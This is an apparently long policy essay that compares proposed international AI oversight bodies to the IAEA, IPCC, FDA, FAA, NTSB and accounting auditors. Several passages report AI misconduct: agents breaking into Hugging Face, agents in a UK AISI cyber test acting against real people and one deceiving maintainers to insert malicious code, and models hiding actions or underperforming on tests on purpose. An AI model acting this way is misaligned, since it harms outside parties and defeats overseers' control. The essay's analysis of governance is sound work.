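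Some proposals do include a rule for inspectors to check. Wasil describes a plan by Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British institute, under which countries would allow research on superintelligence only in one secure international laboratory, and inspectors would look for unauthorised projects elsewhere. Belfield wants each country to regulate its own frontier developers first. An International AI Agency would later check those national regulatory systems, starting from the cooperation between AI safety institutes and working up to trial inspections of data centres. His equivalent of the NPT is a separate institution, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries without a certified system couldn't import the most advanced chips.

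Belfield's separation of the two is helpful because governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than ten years before they signed the NPT. In its early years the IAEA inspected particular reactors and supplies, often because the country selling them made inspection a condition of sale. An AI agency could begin the same way, by inspecting data centres whose owners had agreed to inspection when they bought their chips. It wouldn't need a worldwide ban, but it would depend on the governments that control the chip supply and would cover only the countries that had to buy from them.

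The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would be a poor model for inspecting the countries that lead in AI. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, and it doesn't require them to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. They have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but the IAEA mainly inspects countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty would subject every country to inspection except the United States and China, where nearly all the leading models are made.

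If China and the United States ever accepted inspection, it would probably look more like the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow checked each other's nuclear forces directly. The first treaty let each side keep inspectors around the clock at certain of the other's missile plants, where they could search any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Each side could count the other's missiles without learning how to build them, and both agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance satellites. Chinese and American inspectors could conceivably count chips and measure electricity use in a similar way, without seeing any models.

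START worked because both countries already had such large arsenals that one hidden missile wouldn't have changed much, but a single hidden AI training run might change a lot. The arrangement also broke down when relations worsened. Russia stopped inspections under the last of these treaties in August 2022, then suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

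### Would governments believe the inspectors?

Brundage wants an AI agency to have access and credibility above all. The IAEA earns its credibility with trained staff from many countries and its own laboratory measurements, but governments decide what to do with the results. Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The official consequence of the inspectors' measurements depended on a vote in June 2025, when the declaration against Iran passed with 19 votes in favour, 3 against and 11 abstentions.

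The Board also bargains over resolutions. In September 2021, Western governments dropped a planned resolution against Iran after it agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. That may well have been a good trade, but it means the absence of a resolution is weak evidence that a country has complied. The same would be true of an AI agency with the United States and China on its board.

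The largest members also gain influence through their funding. All IAEA members must contribute to the regular budget, and a member that falls two years behind loses its vote. This makes the budget more secure than the voluntary funding that ICAO's audits increasingly rely on, but the IAEA would still have to cut inspections if it lost the large American share. An AI agency could instead charge a small fee on every registered chip, which would make it less dependent on any one government but somewhat more dependent on the chip industry.

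The IAEA has no spies and only limited means of finding secret sites, so it relies on tips from governments with intelligence services. Some of these tips are valuable, but others are wrong or meant to mislead. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff quickly worked out that the documents were forged, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council. The invasion went ahead two weeks later, and the US government tried unsuccessfully to deny ElBaradei another term.

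The IAEA could contradict its largest contributor because its own staff could check the documents and its inspectors had been to Iraq. An AI agency would find this harder because it might have no physical trace to test, as the IAEA has with uranium particles. If the CIA told it that a Chinese laboratory was hiding a training run, it would need its own engineers, satellite images and electricity data to check the claim, and inspectors with a legal right to visit the site.

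Even good evidence doesn't protect the IAEA from accusations of bias. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) praises its "professional, independent and impartial work", while Iran accuses it of helping to create a pretext for the 2025 attacks. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador Reza Najafi argues that the attacks caused the breakdown in monitoring and that blaming Iran for it means blaming the victim. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but inspectors did have access to the declared enrichment plants until the bombing began.

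Grossi's candidacy for Secretary-General made this worse. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. In September 2026 he was going into the third informal vote with seven supporters and growing opposition, according to La Nación's *Grossi expuso su visión de la ONU en una columna* (2026). Nobody has shown that his candidacy affected the agency's reports on Iran. Still, heads of inspectorates shouldn't be asking for a better job from the governments most interested in a case their agency is investigating. An AI agency could bar its head from seeking another international post while in office and for a few years afterwards.

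## Could a scientific panel advise on AI as the IPCC does on climate?

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, which is one reason they would struggle to agree on inspections. Similar uncertainty about climate led the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme to found the IPCC in 1988. Its job is to tell governments what the published research shows. It can't inspect, fine or forbid anything, and it doesn't recommend policies.

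When the UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, both critics and supporters called it an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). But the AI panel's members decide for themselves what to publish, whereas governments approve the IPCC's most widely read text word by word.

### How governments approve climate science

Nearly every government belongs to the IPCC, and together they decide which reports they want and approve an outline of each. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau that the governments elect, made up mostly of scientists, chooses among them. The IPCC doesn't pay the authors, who usually do the work alongside a university or government job. They assess published research rather than doing new research, and they say how confident anyone can be in it, using words with fixed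 meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90 per cent.

IPCC drafts go to outside experts for review, then to experts and governments together. An older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally allows eight weeks for the expert review. The authors have to answer every comment, and the 2021 report on the physical science received more than 78,000.

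The authors also write a Summary for Policymakers, the part that ministers and journalists are most likely to read. Government delegates go through it line by line, usually for about a week, and every sentence needs consensus. The authors attend and can refuse a change that their chapters don't support. Governments only "accept" the chapters, meaning that they consider them a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject (IPCC, 2024). After acceptance, the authors can make substantive changes to the chapters only to keep them consistent with the summary.

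*Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, describes how governments exert influence well before the approval session, through the election of the bureau, the report's outline and the choice of authors. Delegates often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.

The approval process produces a text that governments find hard to disown. In 2021 the delegates, including those of Saudi Arabia and Russia, approved a sentence stating that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. A negotiator who disputes that at a climate conference is contradicting a statement their own government approved.

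Government approval can remove much of a summary's content. In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve an IPCC summary on ways of cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that they had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. Any sentence that made even one government uncomfortable was at risk. Delegates also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have affected arguments about who should pay for emissions cuts. The charts remained in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

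The process is also slow. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate has become more politicised. In 2024 and 2025 governments met repeatedly without agreeing when the next main reports should come out. Some wanted them in time for a 2028 review of climate pledges, and others wanted more time.

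### Bengio's report

The countries that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, the first AI counterpart to the IPCC. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

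More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. Australia, for example, chose a research director from its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The panel can comment on the text but can't veto any of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Like the IPCC, these experts make no specific policy recommendations.

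Even a yearly report turned out to be too slow. OpenAI announced striking results from its o3 model after the first edition was written, so Bengio had to add a note about them. Later in 2025 the team began publishing shorter "Key Updates". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could capture the pace of change. A few months before the next full edition, the second update, on risk management, reported that three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon.

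### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The second counterpart, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a broader mandate and a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly created it through a resolution adopted without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution calls for an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Panel must summarise existing research, avoid prescribing policy and leave out military uses.

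Choosing the members was more contentious. Anyone could apply, and governments could nominate people. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint, with no more than two from any country or employer.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments and called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote. Two Americans still sit on the Panel, since members serve in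 a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

The three-year term began in February 2026, and the Panel first met in March. It elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. In a preliminary report published on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.

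In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief that September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces the main findings. The Panel found that basic cybersecurity had failed, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It didn't predict a severe loss of control. The IPCC could hardly have published an assessment of a particular company's accident within months.

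The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

### Who holds the evidence

Climate scientists share most of their data, which makes the IPCC's conclusions easier to trust because sceptics with funding can check them. In 2010 Richard Muller, an American physicist who doubted the temperature records, began recalculating them from the original weather station readings. Part of his funding came from a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist whose companies refine oil. Muller's team found essentially the same warming as other researchers had.

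Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can check most of those companies' internal tests. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, the UN Panel reports, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) predicted that a panel would miss the most current information, which companies keep to themselves, if it insisted on peer-reviewed research, and might be unable to check what companies told it if it used that instead.

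Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the objection doesn't reflect hostility to the idea. It is a fair objection, although the Panel had few alternatives. The Panel could at least mark which findings outsiders have reproduced. It would also have more evidence to draw on if government testers published their results, so the American centre's pause in June 2026 reduced what was available to it.

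Agreement between the two AI reports is weaker evidence than it looks because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. The UN Panel also cites the International AI Safety Report for one of its main arguments, that governments must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late.

### What would count as a finding?

For decades climate scientists disagreed about how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, but they agreed on the quantity they were trying to estimate. In 1979 an American panel put it between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, and the IPCC narrowed the likely range substantially only in 2021.

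AI researchers have no measure of danger comparable to temperature, as CAISSI's unfinished guidance on uplift shows. They have benchmarks, but the UN Panel lists problems with these besides memorised answers. A model may score so well that the test can't distinguish it from a better one. Some models can also recognise a test and may do worse on purpose.

Measuring the effects of AI on society isn't much easier. The Panel cites one study in which employment of young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, and Danish research that found almost no effect. Both could be right, because countries' labour markets differ. The Panel concludes that nobody can yet say what form the effects will take. This is honest, but it gives finance ministers little to act on.

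Even the definition of AI is in dispute. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel's definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that its wording seems neutral but is political. A law that copied the definition might make it slightly easier for a developer to blame the system.

### How quickly the findings age

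The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the growth during any period is:

growth = 2<sup>months ÷ doubling time</sup>

| Period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (drafting the Panel's first report) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months (between annual reports) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
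| 6 years (an IPCC cycle) | about 1,250 times | about 260,000 times |

Few trends keep doubling for six years, so the last row is not a reliable forecast. But even if the panel reported every year, the systems described in one report could handle only a fraction of what their successors could by the time the next report appeared.

A panel could separate slow work from fast work, as a testing institute can. Its annual report would cover lasting findings, such as why tests mislead, and short briefs would cover test scores and incidents. Oweke points out a risk, which is that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the main report.

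### Experts who have worked for the companies

By Oweke's count, four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. This isn't unusual in itself, since the IPCC has had authors from ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco. But technology companies control most of the evidence about AI, as oil companies never did with the climate. An AI panel still needs industry's expertise, as standards committees do.

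Publishing members' interests would help more than excluding these people. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts, and members to keep doing so, but it doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report. The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave. The IPCC also keeps members' declarations confidential, though a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

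*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Readers can't tell whether such ties matter without knowing who has which interests and who steps aside when those interests are relevant. Tucker and colleagues sensibly propose a conflicts committee with rules on disclosure and recusal, and pooled funding so that no donor pays for a particular report.

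### Should governments approve the text?

Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that developing countries wanted governments to have at least a loose role in guiding the Panel, and that rich countries fiercely opposed this. Oweke sees a trade-off, because scientists with no connection to governments may produce excellent reports that ministers don't feel obliged to read.

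The Carnegie Endowment also favoured involving governments deeply, because this can give scientific conclusions political legitimacy. When governments have to approve a text, their officials read it closely and argue about it before publication, while the authors can still respond. Without government approval, a government can dismiss the UN Panel's findings as the opinion of 40 people. The preliminary report makes this easy by stating that it doesn't represent the views of the UN or any government.

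However, it is hard to imagine the September brief surviving line-by-line approval. It dealt with an American company's accident and concluded that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was unravelling. The American delegation would have had good reason to oppose that conclusion, and other governments with AI companies might have joined in. Even if the authors had refused to add anything false, as IPCC authors can, delegates could still have deleted accurate findings.

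Approving a summary also binds governments less than defenders of the process hope. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

The two AI panels are more independent of governments than the IPCC, and that seems the better choice for now. Governments aren't negotiating a treaty that depends on an agreed account of AI's risks, so requiring government approval would delay reports by months and make them less candid, with little benefit. The case for approval would be stronger if governments began negotiating limits on training, because each side would then need a common text that the other couldn't disown.

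There are also arrangements in between. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. If governments sat on such a council, they could record their disagreement without deleting any of the report. The footnotes wouldn't commit them to the rest of the text, but would show readers who objected to what.

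### When governments act on advice

Advice gains authority when people with more power use it, as has happened with NIST's guidance. Volunteers wrote the IPCC's manual for counting greenhouse gases, but countries now have to use its methods when they report their emissions under the Paris Agreement. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court also relied partly on the IPCC's findings when it ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. An AI company that ignored a danger the UN Panel had described would find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it.

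The report on 1.5 degrees had very different effects in different countries. The four governments that refused to welcome it did little in response. Britain asked its statutory climate advisers what the report meant for national policy, and in June 2019 Parliament set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. British ministers already had a climate law they could amend and an official body that could use a global finding to recommend a national target.

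Scientific advice worked even better for the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members. It helped that industry could develop substitutes. In March 1988, days after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals, said it would stop producing them.

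AI has no treaty like this, and a company can't simply swap a dangerous frontier model for a safe one that does the same work. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, also voted against the UN Panel's membership. Its delegate said in the debate that Washington would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. An advisory panel wouldn't take any authority from Washington, but the remark suggests that Washington would be wary of its reports.

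For now, the Panel's findings go to the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can't adopt binding rules. The founding resolution requires the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting to consult governments on shared priorities for governing AI, which gives the Panel's next report a better chance of influencing those priorities. The results of the consultations feed into a wider review of the UN's digital policy, where the governments the Panel advises may also decide whether the Panel continues.

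## Could an agency approve models or investigate accidents, as safety regulators do?

The UN Panel can warn governments about a dangerous model, but it can't keep one off the market or make a company explain an accident. National safety bodies do these things for other products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. The NTSB has the least authority of the three because it can't order changes, but it is the most independent.

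### The burden of proof at the FDA

In September 1960 an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept sending the application back as incomplete. She was still doing this in late 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American.

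Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company must show in controlled trials that the drug works and that its benefits justify its risks. If the evidence is weak, the FDA can refuse approval. An American AI company, by contrast, doesn't have to apply to anyone before it releases a model. The government has to notice the danger itself and then find a law that lets it act.

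The FDA has great authority but only moderate independence. The president can dismiss its commissioner, and fees from drug companies pay for about two-thirds of its work on medicines. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although no member of its outside advisory panel had voted to accept the more favourable of two trials as primary evidence that the drug worked. A congressional inquiry later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer.

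### Approving something with no stated use

The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, dose and group of patients, and the trials test that use. In much the same way, it has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. That works because the software does one task and doctors can check its answers.

A frontier model has no stated use, so a reviewer would have to weigh everything people might do with it. Even so, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft law in Congress, sets a test rather like the FDA's. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill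 or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths:

expected deaths = 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

A reviewer might decide that better software and faster medical research are worth that risk. But if the true probability is 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths is 10,000, and nobody can currently tell these two probabilities apart. FDA reviewers also make hard trade-offs, but they have trials that measure how often a drug helps or harms patients.

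Approval at release would also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, interfere with the training of its successor. Testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, because it tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do more of that work inside companies, but the argument is sound. The FDA partly addresses the same problem with drugs by requiring companies to get permission before they begin human trials, as well as before they sell the drug. An AI regulator could similarly require approval before a company's own staff start using a powerful new model.

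The US government had no such system when it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that officials acted because people might get around the models' safeguards, a risk that Anthropic called minimal. Fable 5 returned with extra safeguards, including one that passed requests to another model, Opus 4.8, if they triggered its security controls (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*). That outcome may have been sensible, but under an approval law, Anthropic would have known in advance what evidence it needed and received a decision it could challenge.

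### What Boeing checked for the FAA

Aircraft certification depends on agreed tests. For example, the maker of a large airliner has to show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every requirement, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this arrangement. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

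The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first left 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's employees, and by November 2016 had handed over 79 of 91. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but FAA engineers didn't fully understand the change. An international panel of regulators found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt such pressure, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds, rather than the four usually assumed, to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

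The FAA had the authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the plane could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other large countries had already done so. Many of those countries had originally relied on the FAA's certificate, but European regulators did their own review before they let the MAX fly again. This suggests that one international certificate for AI might not spare governments the work of checking models themselves.

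In 2020, Congress let aircraft manufacturers' employees keep doing safety checks on the FAA's behalf, but it required the FAA to approve each of those employees and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. AI companies already do most of the testing of their own models, but no regulator approves the testers, and they have no rulebook to apply.

The lack of agreed standards is the harder problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it's too early to talk about "verifying" or "auditing" a company's claims that humans will stay in control of its AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine that control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that the model learned to do well on that benchmark. Companies' claims are also too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit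 that evaluates frontier models, would rather have outsiders investigate the open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

This rules out a general safety certificate for now, but a regulator could still certify narrower things, such as how well a company protects its model weights or whether its monitoring covers every place it runs a model.

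### The crash investigator that can't give orders

Congress created the NTSB in 1967. A 1974 law moved it out of the Transportation Department, because an investigator inside the department might hesitate to blame the department. The NTSB can subpoena records and must publish its reports, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

The NTSB reports that recipients have adopted just over 80 per cent of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body without enforcement powers, but the NTSB itself judges whether a response is good enough, and the figure doesn't show how long recipients took to act. The NTSB first called for automatic braking systems for trains in 1970, Congress required them on many lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. In the meantime, accidents that such systems would have prevented killed about 300 people.

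The NTSB's recommendations carry weight partly because many go to the FAA or another regulator that can turn them into rules, and because the transportation secretary has to reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. In September 2019 the NTSB told the FAA that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to MCAS without the many other alarms that went off in the two crashes. The FAA could then make Boeing change its assumptions. An AI investigator in Washington would have no equivalent regulator to write to, so it probably couldn't expect 80 per cent of its recommendations to be adopted.

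The NTSB also makes good use of companies' expertise. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to supply engineers as "parties" to the investigation, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. The parties help establish the facts and can comment, but the NTSB writes the conclusions. Nobody can use its report as evidence in a damages suit, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

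The NTSB's independence has weakened recently. The law gives its board members the same protection against dismissal that members of the Federal Trade Commission had, but President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. That protection may not survive the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*. The NTSB's separate status and its duty to publish don't depend on that protection.

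### What counts as an AI accident?

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately if somebody dies or is seriously injured on a flight, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. It must also preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. This definition of an accident is hard to dispute, and crashes are difficult to hide.

AI has the beginnings of such a system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Obernolte and Trahan draft's own definition of a "critical safety incident" covers theft of a model's weights, loss of control of the model, and any failure of its risk-mitigation measures. Users get around some safeguard nearly every day, so the last category, taken literally, would produce more reports than an investigator could handle. A better definition would cover incidents that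 cause actual harm above a set threshold, as well as near misses in which a model acted against real people or systems without permission.

Access to evidence is less of a technical obstacle. An AI agent's recorded actions and reasoning can serve much like a flight recorder, and investigators can sometimes rerun the same model in a copy of the same situation, which isn't possible with an aircraft crash. The difficulty is legal, because the developer usually owns the records and the model. In July 2026, METR set out the questions that an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. It then investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published its report in August. METR has no subpoena power, so it depends on what companies agree to show it.

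### When the tester is involved

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an accident in the institute's own testing in July 2026. The institute was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge and had given them access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, public software project by deceiving its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting harm.

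The institute then investigated itself, and its account is fairly frank. It had deliberately switched on internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were off. Errors in some tasks made them look impossible to solve as intended. The institute could not monitor the agents in real time. It also admits it was too slow to reconsider these risks as models became more capable. But the same document calls UK AISI "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a judgement that an outside investigator would probably have left to readers.

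Everyone involved has a stake in how the 19 unauthorised actions are explained. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two, so both companies have a serious problem if the models' training was mostly to blame. The problem is UK AISI's if the test's design was mostly to blame. In October, UK AISI published a second inquiry, on why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Its staff may well have got the answer right, but they were judging their own decisions.

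The institute also plans an outside review by METR and was still settling the scope with them when it published the report. METR is well qualified, having just done similar work on Hugging Face, but it isn't disinterested. It works closely with Anthropic, and because it tests models itself, it has a stake in how people judge what the institute calls common practice among evaluators. METR has also had two security incidents of its own this year, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

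Crash investigation offers a better arrangement. The NTSB can examine the FAA's mistakes as freely as Boeing's because it is independent of both. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport but separate from the aviation regulator, so Britain could mostly copy a structure it already has. A small AI investigation office could have the power to demand records from developers and government testers. UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI would supply experts as parties to an investigation, and the office would write the findings.

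An international agency could help with cases that cross borders, like this one, which involved a British tester and American models. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built it may take part, which is how the NTSB joined both MAX inquiries. An AI accident may not have an obvious location, so governments could agree that the country where the agent was running leads, and that the developer's country and any country with victims can join. This looks much easier to negotiate than inspections, because governments would not have to agree on how dangerous AI is in general.

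### Auditors after Enron

In company accounting, by contrast, private firms check the accounts and a public body checks those firms. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding enormous debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave it a reason not to upset its client.

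Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, appoints its members. The company still hires and pays its own auditor, although directors from outside management now choose the firm.

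In about 46 per cent of the 2023 inspections, the board's inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Accounting has detailed rules about what a company must count and how, which AI auditors would lack.

### Who would choose an AI company's auditor?

The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would go further than Sarbanes-Oxley by assigning auditors. It would also help new audit firms enter the market. The federation points out that safety claims about AI still come from developers or from evaluators they have chosen, which people would not accept for toys or cars.

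An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who assigns auditors. Factories there normally hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment contributed. The second team could also check a reading by measuring the chimney again, and no AI test is yet as dependable.

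The clearinghouse has two weaknesses. Participation would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. And if only two or three organisations can do the deepest assessments, it won't make much difference who assigns them, so the funding for new auditors is more important than it might seem.

The Obernolte and Trahan draft covers developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Licensed private verifiers would check whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its safety framework, governance and monitoring were adequate. A verifier would therefore have to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, and a company could look for one that took a generous view of the benefits. A licence that the government can withdraw would discourage this only if somebody regularly repeated a sample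 of the verifiers' work.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an organisation of their own to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The Authority can fine or expel its members, and federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong. Without a similar law, companies could choose to leave an AI version.

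For now, outside audits rest on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged in September 2026 to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. "Auditor" could also cover very different arrangements. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI presents the outside assessors it announced in November as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but adds that they fall short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman.

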